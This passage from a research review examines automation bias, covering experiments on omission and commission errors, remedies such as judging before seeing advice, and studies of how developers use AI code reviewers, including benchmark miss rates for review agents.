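Vasconcelos and colleagues agree with Fok and Weld that easier verification helps, but they disagree about why explanations failed in an earlier experiment that asked people whether reviews were positive or negative. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the task may have been so easy that the explanations saved no effort. Fok and Weld say that people could not establish the right answer from highlighted words. In the model, the first problem is with *c* and the second is with *q*. An experiment could separate them by using longer and more difficult reviews with the same kind of highlighting. The highlights should start to help if Vasconcelos and colleagues are right, but if Fok and Weld are right, people should continue to accept wrong classifications however hard the reviews become.

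Explanations can also increase overreliance. Fok and Weld cite studies in which the mere presence of an explanation increased people's trust, in one case regardless of its quality. Such an explanation lowers the person's estimate of *p* without making the check any easier, so the person checks less. In the maze studies, there was no sign of this with the written directions, which led to about as much overreliance as no explanation.

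Conversational AI may make this problem harder to notice. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work less demanding with the AI, even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. The study did not vary how hard the AI's answers were to check, so it can't show whether easier checking would have helped. But the results show that users' reports of less effort are poor evidence that an aid has made checking easier, since people also save effort by not checking.

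Hondrich and Ruschemeier argue that checking depends on the system, the user and the circumstances, and that the weakest of the three determines how well it works. A clear explanation would then be of little use to a clinician with no time to read it. This is plausible, and the model gives a similar result, because a very low *q* makes a check useless whatever the stakes. But the evidence they cite comes from studies that changed one factor at a time. To show that the weakest factor sets the limit, an experiment would have to improve a stronger factor and find that errors did not fall.

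The difference between flags and clean reports also limits what explanations can do. Fok and Weld point out that a valid route quickly proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, an aid can support a flag with evidence, such as the input that crashes a program, but it usually has no comparable evidence for a clean report. It can list the files and kinds of fault it covered, which shows the reviewer where it didn't search but doesn't prove that the covered files are free of defects. In the maze studies, the AI always named an exit, so the results apply to commission errors and don't show whether explanations can reduce omission errors.

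## What reduces omission errors and commission errors?

No remedy in the main experiments reliably reduces both omission and commission errors. People catch more of an aid's misses after seeing it miss problems, and accept fewer of its wrong diagnoses after seeing it give one, but neither experience seems to reduce the other kind of error. People who judge a case before seeing the aid's advice are less likely to follow wrong advice, but this takes time and they may also benefit less from correct advice. Assigning responsibility has had mixed results, and adding a second person who shares the same aid made no clear difference.

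### Seeing the aid fail

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. During training, half of them saw the aid miss two of ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had caught. The other half trained with a flawless aid and were told only that it might fail.

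In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard a warning, 80% missed that fault too, compared with 18% of those who had seen misses in training. The percentages imply about ten students in each group, so roughly eight people against two. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the difference had almost disappeared (22% against 18%). The warned students had apparently learned from one miss during the task what the others had learned in training.

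The training therefore mainly prevented the first omission error, which is valuable where a single error could be disastrous. It also depended on students finding out about the misses. The experimenter told them, whereas a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for years. The extra vigilance also took more work. While the aid was silent, students who had seen misses made about 19 requests for information a minute, a third more than the others.

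For the last fault, the aid named the wrong cause, and 74% of students accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. This comparison is a weak test of the training, because by then the aid had missed two faults in both groups. The first nine faults are a better test, because only one group had seen misses at that point. Both groups checked the aid's diagnoses equally thoroughly, looking at about 60% of the relevant readings on average.

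Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Manzey, Bahner and Hüper showed students wrong diagnoses during training instead of missed problems. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often when the aid reported no problem. People seem to learn which part of an aid is unreliable, so training to reduce both omission and commission errors has to include both missed problems and wrong diagnoses.

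Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested whether seeing a wrong diagnosis also reduces commission errors. They used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All 88 then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis accepted the final one (4.5%), compared with nine of the other 44 (20%). Both had seen 20 correct diagnoses in between, so the effect might fade, but two people are too few to tell. The experiment did not test omission errors.

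Seeing failures can also make people trust an aid too little. According to Romeo and Conti, Nourani and colleagues (2022) found that people who encountered a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. The students in the first experiment saw the aid miss one in five faults during training. If a real aid misses one problem in a hundred, the same training could lead people to spend far more time checking than necessary.

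### Warnings and instructions

Skitka's second cockpit experiment compared three sets of instructions. The first group was told that they could check the aid's directives against their instruments, and the second was told that they must. The third group was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. The groups followed 64%, 55% and 43% of the wrong directives, and only the third group's rate was significantly lower than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive had no effect.

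None of these instructions significantly changed omission errors, even though the third group had learned to monitor the instruments without waiting for the aid. One possible reason is that a directive from the aid reminds people of the lesson, but they get no such reminder when the aid fails to report a problem. Participants also made fewer omission errors than commission errors, which left less room for improvement.

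*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the best-instructed group followed more than 40% of the wrong directives.

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested a warning in personnel selection. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, had to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognise. Some participants read a warning that such systems make errors, with an instruction to check all the relevant information.

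The warning led participants to check more but did not improve their choices. For the first job, warned participants opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group. They chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants, against 4.10 in the control group, not a significant difference. For the second job, they did most of their extra checking in transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but the dashboard's errors were visible only on other pages. They chose an average of 4.39 suitable applicants, against 4.46 in the control group.

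The task was probably too easy to show much benefit, since every group averaged more than four out of five. The score also combined all mistakes, so it can't show whether the warning affected people who followed a wrong high rating differently from people who overlooked an underrated applicant.

Warned participants rated their own decisions higher than the control group rated theirs (4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale). But two of the four questions behind that rating were about how thoroughly they had considered the information, so the difference may partly reflect the extra checking.

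### Does more checking lead to better decisions?

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments published between 2015 and 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Healthcare was the most common field, with 11 studies. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to improve decisions, and that getting users to engage with the evidence is the most promising remedy. They cite Kupfer and colleagues' experiment as showing that more thorough checking improved accuracy.

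The experiment gives weaker support than that. Kupfer and colleagues found correlations of 0.28 to 0.49 between how much participants used the pages that could reveal the errors and how many suitable applicants they chose. Careful people may both check more and choose better, so these correlations don't show that making people check more would help. The warning made people check more, but their choices did not measurably improve.

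Kupfer and colleagues rejected their hypothesis that a dashboard with a single overall score would reduce checking. People spent less time on the first screen of the single-score version, which had less to read, but their use of the other pages did not differ significantly between versions. Romeo and Conti nevertheless say that dashboards with a single overall score reduced checking.

### Responsibility for the outcome

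Kupfer and colleagues told a third group that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's ratings and that they would have to explain their choices afterwards. These participants reported feeling more responsible than the control group, but they neither checked significantly more nor chose better.

Kupfer and colleagues cite an earlier flight simulation by Skitka's group in which making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions did reduce automation bias. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that participants in any experiment already expect the researchers to judge them, so an instruction about responsibility may add little. They also cite research in which accountability helped when people had to answer for how they reached a decision, but not when they had to answer for its outcome.

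In their simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some of the professional pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the experiment. Conscientiousness might lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check the instruments, in which case making less conscientious pilots accountable would not have the same effect.

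### A second person

Two people should catch more problems than one person if they make their errors independently. The average miss rate for unannounced events in Skitka's second experiment was 31%. If each member of a pair independently missed events at that rate, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31).

Skitka compared 48 pairs with 48 people working alone and found no significant difference in omission or commission errors. An experiment of this size would probably have detected the fall from 31% to 10% that an independent check would produce, so the second person probably added much less than that.

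The experiment's design helps explain this result. Both members of a pair monitored the same screen with the same aid, so when the aid gave no alert, both could assume that nothing was wrong. The co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, and only the pilot could press the buttons. Skitka adds that people often make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. The result therefore applies to two people who share an aid and a display. The experiment did not test independent reviewers, and a second reviewer who worked separately and never saw the aid's output would be much closer to that case.

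### Judging before seeing the advice

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the aid's. Agudo and colleagues (2024), reviewed by Romeo and Conti, found that people who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice: having them decide first and then revise, making them wait for the advice, or showing it only if they asked. According to Romeo and Conti, these methods reduced agreement with wrong recommendations more than explanations did, and people performed about as well when the AI was right. Because the result combines all three methods, we can't tell how much deciding first contributed. Participants found the three methods more demanding and preferred systems that only explained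 their recommendations.

Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found more of a trade-off in medical diagnosis. Showing clinicians the AI's advice first improved accuracy, but also made wrong advice more influential. When clinicians judged first, some held on to their own answer after the AI contradicted it. Others came to trust the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

Whether judging first helps overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. Let *w* be the share of cases where it is wrong, *g* the gain in accuracy from judging first in those cases, and *l* the loss in accuracy in the cases where it is right. Judging first then improves overall accuracy if

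*w* · *g* > (1 − *w*) · *l*, or equivalently *w* > *l* / (*g* + *l*)

Suppose that judging first raises accuracy by 25 percentage points when the aid is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the aid is right. It then helps only if the aid is wrong in more than one case in six. People would make four more correct decisions per 100 if the aid were wrong in 30% of cases, but two fewer if it were wrong in 10%. If the loss when the aid is right is close to zero, as Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest, judging first improves accuracy however good the aid is, and the only drawback is the time it takes.

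Judging first can take a lot of extra time, because the person has to do the task unaided before the aid can help. If it adds four minutes to each case, the four extra correct decisions in the example take 400 minutes, or 100 minutes each. Hurrying can make the method less effective. Cao and colleagues (2023), also in Romeo and Conti's review, had people judge first under time limits. People with less time for the final decision moved more towards the AI's answer, while those with longer to look at the case beforehand relied more on their own judgement.

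These studies mostly measured agreement with wrong suggestions, so they provide more evidence about commission errors than about omission errors. In principle, judging first should also reduce omission errors, because people who haven't yet seen a clean report can't treat it as a reason to stop searching. But someone who knows that an aid will check the same material later may still search less carefully. In the British mammogram trial, telling readers to look at the films before the prompts did not prevent extra misses. The readers did not have to record a decision first, however, and requiring that might have made a difference.

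### Suspicion and discrimination

A remedy that only makes people more suspicious reduces some errors but increases others. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, explains why. In this model, each item gives the reviewer an impression of how likely a problem is, and the reviewer objects if that impression is stronger than a threshold. Any threshold produces some errors, because sound items can look bad and faulty ones can look fine.

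The table assumes that a reviewer's impressions of sound and faulty items follow two bell curves of equal width. The averages of the curves are 1.5 standard deviations apart in the first three rows and 2.5 in the last row, where the reviewer is better at telling the items apart.

| Reviewer | Problems missed | Sound items objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Objects readily | 11% | 40% |
| Uses a middle threshold | 23% | 23% |
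| Objects reluctantly | 40% | 11% |
| Uses a middle threshold and discriminates better | 11% | 11% |

Moving a reviewer's threshold for objecting reduces one type of error only by increasing the other. A reviewer who objects more readily will make fewer omission errors when the aid is silent, but will also make more commission errors by accepting its false flags. Getting better at telling real problems from false ones can reduce both types of error.

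People can also use different thresholds depending on whether the aid flags an item. Someone who distrusts the aid may need less evidence to object to an unflagged item and more evidence to accept a flag. This reduces both omission and commission errors, but the person will also raise more needless objections to unflagged items and reject more correct flags. In an experiment that counts only omission and commission errors, this distrust would look like pure improvement. To find out whether a remedy improves discrimination, researchers also have to measure what people do when the aid is right.

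Dratsch's very experienced radiologists met that test, since they were more sceptical only of the wrong suggestions. Making the aid's output easier to check can also help, as the maze experiments suggest. So may teaching people about the subject. Romeo and Conti cite Dikmen and Burns (2022), who found that non-experts relied less on wrong AI predictions when given relevant knowledge of the field. This would be better discrimination if they still accepted correct predictions as often as before.

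## What have experiments on code review found?

Developers accept more incorrect code suggestions when the code is complex, whether the suggestion is labeled as human or AI. In the main experiment on automated reviews, developers who started with a language model's review found no more planted defects than those who started without one. The results do not show how many defects the review caused them to miss. No experiment seems to have measured what reviewers do with faulty code after an automated check reports no problems.

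### Wrong suggestions in complex code

On platforms such as GitHub, someone can answer a review comment with replacement code, which others accept or reject with one click. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, suspected that this convenience makes reviews less effective when the code is complex. Complex code takes more effort to understand and leaves people less certain, so they may rely on a suggestion already in front of them.

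The researchers asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision. The code had either low or high complexity, and a label attributed the revision to a person or to an AI. Different participants saw different combinations. The researchers call accepting an incorrect revision over-compliance and rejecting a correct one under-compliance. Over-compliance with an automated aid is a commission error.

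Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often in complex code. Singh and colleagues found no good statistical evidence that the label affected participants' decisions, or that complexity mattered more under one label than the other.

Complexity had no such effect on the medical students in the prescribing experiment, possibly because a longer list of medicines did not make an alert harder to check. Complex code does make a revision harder to check, because the reviewer usually has to understand the surrounding code first. The result of the code review experiment therefore fits the idea that verification complexity matters more than task complexity, although that experiment did not vary the two separately.

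Complexity may simply make correct and incorrect code harder to tell apart. Case, Ore and Stolee, of North Carolina State University, describe earlier research in which students judged whether a code change preserved a program's behaviour. The students were right 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing if "yes" and "no" were the only answers. Case and colleagues point out that the tasks were highly complex, which may have made the students look less capable than they were.

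Alternatively, complexity may make reviewers more willing to accept whatever someone proposes. Signal detection theory predicts a different pattern of errors in each case. In the table, the average impressions of correct and incorrect revisions are two standard deviations apart, except in the second row, where they are one standard deviation apart. In the third row, reviewers have lowered their threshold for accepting a revision by half a standard deviation.

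| Code | Incorrect revisions accepted | Correct revisions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16% | 16% |
| Complex, and harder to judge | 31% | 31% |
| Complex, and reviewers accept more readily | 31% | 7% |

Singh and colleagues report that reviewers accept more incorrect revisions when code is more complex. This could be because complex code is harder to judge, or because reviewers give suggestions more benefit of the doubt. The rate at which reviewers reject correct revisions would distinguish these explanations, because it would rise with complexity under the first and fall under the second.

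### Is it automation bias if a human label has the same effect?

Neither the label comparison nor the complexity comparison can settle whether automation bias occurred, because both compare people who all had a suggestion.

The right unaided control is less obvious when reviewers judge a supplied revision than when they search for defects, because people without a supplied revision have to write their own and may also introduce a fault. Suppose that reviewers accept a faulty revision 30% of the time in simple code and 45% of the time in complex code, and that people who write their own revision introduce a comparable fault 10% and 25% of the time. The excess error rate is 20 percentage points in both cases, so complexity increases errors but not bias. If people writing their own revision introduced a fault only 15% of the time in complex code, the excess would rise from 20 points in simple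 code to 30 in complex code.

If people accepted wrong suggestions mainly because they think computers are more accurate than people, the AI label should have raised acceptance, but it had no effect. This fits better with explanations that don't depend on the source, such as saving effort. A reviewer who finds the code hard to follow can avoid the work by accepting a suggested revision, whether it comes from a colleague or a machine. If that is the reason, it is reasonable to treat automation bias in this task as one case of a broader over-reliance on ready-made suggestions, and hiding the AI label would do little to reduce it.

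Even if reviewers accept incorrect revisions from colleagues and an AI tool at the same rate, they can accept many more errors from the tool if it proposes more incorrect revisions. For example, if they accept 30% from either source, two incorrect revisions a week from colleagues lead to an average of 0.6 accepted errors a week, while 20 from the tool lead to six.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect of the label. If all 385 participants judged an incorrect revision, the difference in acceptance rates between the two labels would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, assuming rates near 50%. If only half did, the margin would be about 14 points.

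A label also reproduces only part of the experience of working with an AI tool. People in the flight simulations became less watchful after seeing automation work well for some time, but a reviewer who sees a label in a single experimental task has no such history with the source. Real AI revisions may also contain different mistakes from human ones, or look more polished. Singh and colleagues held the revision constant, which isolated the effect of believing that an AI wrote it. That belief may account for only a small part of the total effect of working with an AI tool.

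### Starting from a language model's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, studied reviewers who receive a list of comments. Their 29 participants had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and all but one were working as professional developers. They completed 72 reviews of 12 small Java or Python programs, 75 to 528 lines long, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Most of the issues, such as duplicated code or a misleading comment, made the code harder to maintain, and roughly a quarter to a third were functional defects.

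Developers started 24 of the reviews without an existing review, another 24 with a review by GPT-4, and the last 24 with a review that pointed out every planted issue. GPT-4 had received the program and a one-sentence request for a detailed review. The researchers had written the complete review themselves and had ChatGPT reword it, but they presented it as automated. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

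| | No review supplied | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

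Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. (The means in the table imply 81%, so Tufano and colleagues presumably calculated a share for each review and averaged the shares.) The researchers did not measure how many of the kept issues were wrong, and many may have been valid, so the 89% is not a rate of commission errors.

The comments that developers kept were often minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2. Among the other issues, those that developers found unaided averaged 1.8 and those that GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6. In one case GPT-4 suggested adding comments to a method that was already easy to follow. It also missed a serious planted bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16. The ratings are only a rough guide because the two raters agreed fairly little (a weighted kappa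 of 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The supplied reviews did not save time. Developers who received one took somewhat longer, although the differences were not statistically significant. Even with the complete review, they spent time reading the comments and checking them against the code. They also added more than five issues of their own on average, so they did not rely on the automated review alone. The experiment may have encouraged this diligence, since developers had no other pull requests waiting and knew that researchers would read their reviews.

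GPT-4 missed most of the planted issues, but it is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current tools. How developers responded to an incomplete review is more relevant today. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a 2026 benchmark of code review agents, still cites a controlled experiment with these results as its evidence against trusting AI reviews too much.

### How many issues did the automated review make developers miss?

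GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted issues, and the developers who received them reported a median of 50%. If the developers kept every planted issue that GPT-4 had found, they added only 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, missing about 86% of the issues that GPT-4 had not reported.

This looks like a severe case of automation bias, because developers without a supplied review missed only 50% of the planted issues. But that 50% covers all the issues, including those that GPT-4 found. The ones it missed may also have been harder for people to see, as the cancers that detection software missed were for mammogram readers. The excess omission rate depends on how good unaided developers were at finding the issues that GPT-4 reported:

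| Unaided developers find this share of the issues GPT-4 reported | So they find this share of the issues it missed | Excess omission rate with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 36 points |
| 70% | 36% | 22 points |
| 90% | 21% | 7 points |
| 100% | 14% | 0 points |

The calculation is rough because it combines a mean with two medians. It shows that the overall detection rates are compatible with a large bias or with none. Tufano and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could calculate the figure directly by comparing the two groups only on the issues GPT-4 missed.

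Tufano and colleagues also used a statistical model to account for the program, the type of issue and the developer's experience. They estimated that receiving GPT-4's review made practically no difference to the odds of finding a planted issue, but the 95% confidence interval implied by their figures runs from half the odds to double. If half of unaided developers find an issue, that interval means that between a third and two thirds would find it with GPT-4's review.

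The researchers interpret the results as evidence that the automated review drew developers' attention to the places it mentioned. Developers who started without a review commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started with GPT-4's review. In one Java program, three unaided developers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned, compared with three such issues among three developers who had GPT-4's review.

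Part of this difference would arise even if the supplied review had no effect on where developers looked. Two people who keep the same supplied comments are commenting on the same lines, which lowers the number of different lines the group covers. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in all three conditions. To tell whether developers also searched more narrowly, the researchers would need to count only the comments developers added themselves, or track what they read.

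Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code first, then use the automated review as a further check. This fits the experiments in which people judged a case before seeing an aid's advice. However, none of the 72 reviews followed that order, so their study did not test the recommendation.

### Does an existing comment narrow the search?

An earlier experiment, reported in *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), tested more directly whether comments distract reviewers from other problems. In it, 85 developers each reviewed a code change. Some saw an existing review comment about one bug, while a control group saw the same code without the comment. The code also contained a second bug of the same type and a bug of a different type.

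The researchers expected the comment to help developers find the similar bug and distract them from the different one. They based this prediction on availability bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes to mind easily. In a separate psychological test, about 70% of the participants showed this bias.

The comment changed the detection of only one of the four bugs studied, for the better. It pointed out that a method did not check whether an input was null (missing), which reviewers seldom look for. Developers who saw the comment were much more likely to find another missing check of the same kind, and they were not detectably worse at finding the bug of a different kind.

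A comment about one bug works like an aid that correctly flags one problem and leaves another unreported. On that reading, Spadini and colleagues found no excess omission errors, but their experiment could have missed a sizeable effect. If the developers were spread evenly over the two code changes and the two conditions, each group had about 21 people. For a bug that half of them find, the margin of error on the difference between conditions is about 30 percentage points, so the experiment could not have ruled out an effect as large as the 25-point increase for mammogram readers when the software marked nothing.

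A full automated review might still narrow a reader's search for problems where a single comment does not. A reader who sees nine comments spread over the whole program may infer that all of it was inspected and that the remaining code is sound. One comment about a missing check gives little reason to think that the rest of the file was inspected. An experiment could test this by showing the same comment either alone or as part of a longer review.

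Reviewers also search unevenly when they have no comments to guide them. Tufano and colleagues describe an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which the 106 participants were more likely to find bugs in the files they inspected first. An aid that directs attention to one part of a change may therefore change where a reviewer misses bugs without increasing how many they miss. To detect this, researchers have to plant bugs both where the aid comments and where it does not.

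Spadini and colleagues conclude that visible comments could make shared review more effective than separate reviews. Their results support the weaker claim that a correct comment can help and did no detectable harm. They did not test incorrect comments or compare teams who saw each other's comments with teams whose members worked separately.

### Labels that attribute the code to AI

In other experiments, reviewers were told that an AI wrote or helped to write the code. None of the results suggests that such labels make reviewers less careful.

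In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences in the code could not explain the result.

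Khojah and colleagues measured how long participants' eyes rested on a passage and how far their eyes jumped between resting points. Longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex, but the length of their jumps did not change. The researchers conclude that the label drew more attention without changing how thoroughly people read.

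The label's format and content, rather than distrust of AI, may explain the extra time. The label was a highlighted block that included the prompt supposedly used to generate the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. People might spend just as long on human-written code if it came with a highlighted description of what it should do.

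Looking at code for longer also doesn't necessarily mean finding more defects. Khojah and colleagues planted faults to make the task realistic, but did not measure whether participants found them. They cite work by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. Careful reading may have revealed the bugs, or people may have kept looking at code once they suspected something was wrong.

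Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying message said that the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

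The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. On a standardised scale, it changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). But engineers rated the author's competence 0.18 higher and the code 0.15 higher when they believed a senior engineer had written it. Neither label changed how many comments they left.

Some engineers may not have noticed the disclosure, which was part of a short message and was not highlighted. Butler and colleagues did not ask each participant whether they had seen it. But in a sample of written feedback, engineers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the disclosure and 7 of 236 without it, so at least some of them noticed it.

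The seniority result shows that beliefs about a source can change how professionals judge identical code, so the lack of an AI effect doesn't mean that reviewers ignore such information altogether. Nearly all these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so they may have learned little about the author from the disclosure. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Gai and colleagues in which reviewers at a Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The lower ratings came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves.

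Earlier experiments with students found that labelling code as machine-generated made them more cautious, if anything. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these experiments. In a study by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted slightly fewer changes when these were labelled as machine-generated, but the label referred to an older kind of repair tool. In a study by Tang and colleagues, 28 students checked and repaired code written by a language model. Telling them where the code came from increased some kinds of checking and improved some measures of performance.

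A developer who distrusts AI-written code might still trust an AI reviewer and assume that the code is sound when the reviewer finds nothing wrong. Singh and colleagues came closer to testing automation bias, because their label attributed a recommendation to AI and their participants had to act on it. Butler and colleagues planted bugs in three of their four pieces of code, but they mainly measured ratings of the code and the author, which don't show whether either label changed how many bugs reviewers missed.

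### Clean reports and passing tests

A limited search of research preprints found no experiment that gave reviewers an explicit report of no problems on code with known defects. None of the experiments described here was designed to compare reviewers who saw passing tests with reviewers who saw none. Tufano and colleagues supplied tests of each program's basic functions in all three conditions, and Khojah and colleagues left tests out so that participants would have to rely on reading the code.

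Tufano and colleagues' experiment included one clean report by accident. GPT-4's review of a Python stopwatch program identified no issues, although the program contained four planted ones. The experiment did not analyse this case separately. Its 24 reviews covered 12 programs, so an average of only two developers saw each GPT-4 review. Even if both developers had missed all four issues, that would be weak evidence.

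Results from incomplete reviews can't fill this gap, because a developer who reads a list of several problems learns that the code has faults, while one who reads a clean report doesn't. The mammogram experiment can't be used to measure how much this difference matters, because the films without prompts and those with misplaced prompts contained different cancers.

Passing tests could affect reviewers differently from a clean written report, because a reviewer can inspect a test to see which behaviour it checks. Khojah and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was automated. This shift could help them notice a case the tests did not cover, but it could also lead them to miss a defect visible only in the code.

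In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, a 2026 survey, developers rated their willingness to accept a code change without further explanation if it had passed automated tests. They were less willing when the change was AI-generated, for all eight types of change in the survey. These answers suggest that developers don't consider passing tests sufficient evidence for accepting AI-written code, but the survey didn't measure how often developers overlook defects after seeing that tests passed.

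## How reliable are automated code reviewers, and how do people use them at work?

The best automated reviewer in an October 2026 benchmark missed 28% of known bugs in open-source projects. The false alarm rate of such tools is less clear, because the benchmark did not measure it, and the study that did used older models and short programming exercises. At work, many AI-written pull requests show no sign that a person reviewed them, although most reviewers in one survey said they require more evidence for such changes than for human-written ones.

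### Bugs that review agents miss

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests review agents, language models that can open files, search a repository and run code before they comment on a change. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, uses bugs that people found and fixed in real projects. The researchers traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and asked agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. Each agent ranked its findings by severity. Three language models then judged by majority vote whether any of the top five described the known bug.

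The public part of the benchmark has 1,000 pull requests from 98 projects. A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and people found it only afterwards in the rest.

| Model behind the agent | Missed, of bugs people caught before the merge | Missed, of bugs people found later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 53% | 42% |
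| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34% | 51% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (a small model) | 57% | 77% | 67% |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 were released about five months apart, so miss rates go out of date quickly. A few misses are probably due to errors in the benchmark, since three of the 40 bugs the researchers checked by hand were not valid test cases.

The researchers also calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% comes from how they assembled the benchmark and is not a general measure of human reviewers. The 82.1% assumes no automation bias, meaning that people with an agent would still find every bug they found without one. If people stopped searching and only acted on the agent's correct findings, they would catch the 71.9% that it finds. That is about 10 fewer bugs in every 100 than the combined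 estimate, but still better than unaided review. With Opus 4.6, complete reliance would have been slightly worse than unaided review, much as the break-even calculation for the prescribing experiment would predict for an aid that finds fewer than half of all problems.

### Changes on which agents fail

The researchers estimated how features of the pull request and the bug affected the odds that the agent caught the bug (the chance of catching it divided by the chance of missing it). The last column shows what each odds ratio would do to the detection rate for a bug the agent would otherwise catch 60% of the time.

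| Feature | Odds ratio | Detection rate instead of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Larger change (by one standard deviation, on a log scale) | 0.59 | 47% |
| Pull request fixes a bug rather than adding a feature | 0.52 | 44% |
| Bug affects usability rather than basic function | 0.45 | 41% |
| Bug is severe | 1.91 | 74% |
| Bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 | 80% |

Agents also did worse on pull requests that mixed several kinds of change, such as source code, tests and configuration. The researchers suggest that an agent reviewing a bug fix may concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook new faults the fix introduces.

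The benchmark also includes 800 pull requests from two large private repositories at one company, where detection rates were up to 25.5% lower (apparently percentage points) than on the public projects. In the private repositories, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the public projects, but this difference explained only a fifth of the drop. The models' training data may have included some of the public projects and their later fixes, but could not have included the private code. The miss rates in the table may therefore be lower than a company would find on its own code.

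Across six leading models, review agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but described the bug in only 56.2%. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model accepted a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated the intended behaviour. A human reviewer who reads the same description and sees no objection from the agent may think two sources support the code, when both rest on the author's claim.

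People and agents missed partly different bugs. People were better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. A reviewer should therefore be less reassured when an agent finds no maintainability problems than when it finds no bugs that could cause a crash.

### A clean report on vulnerable code

In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) submitted code with known security holes to a preview version of GitHub's automated reviewer. Across seven datasets with hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, the tool made fewer than 20 comments, mostly about spelling and style. For a deliberately vulnerable version of Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, it reported reviewing 878 of 898 changed files and made no comments.

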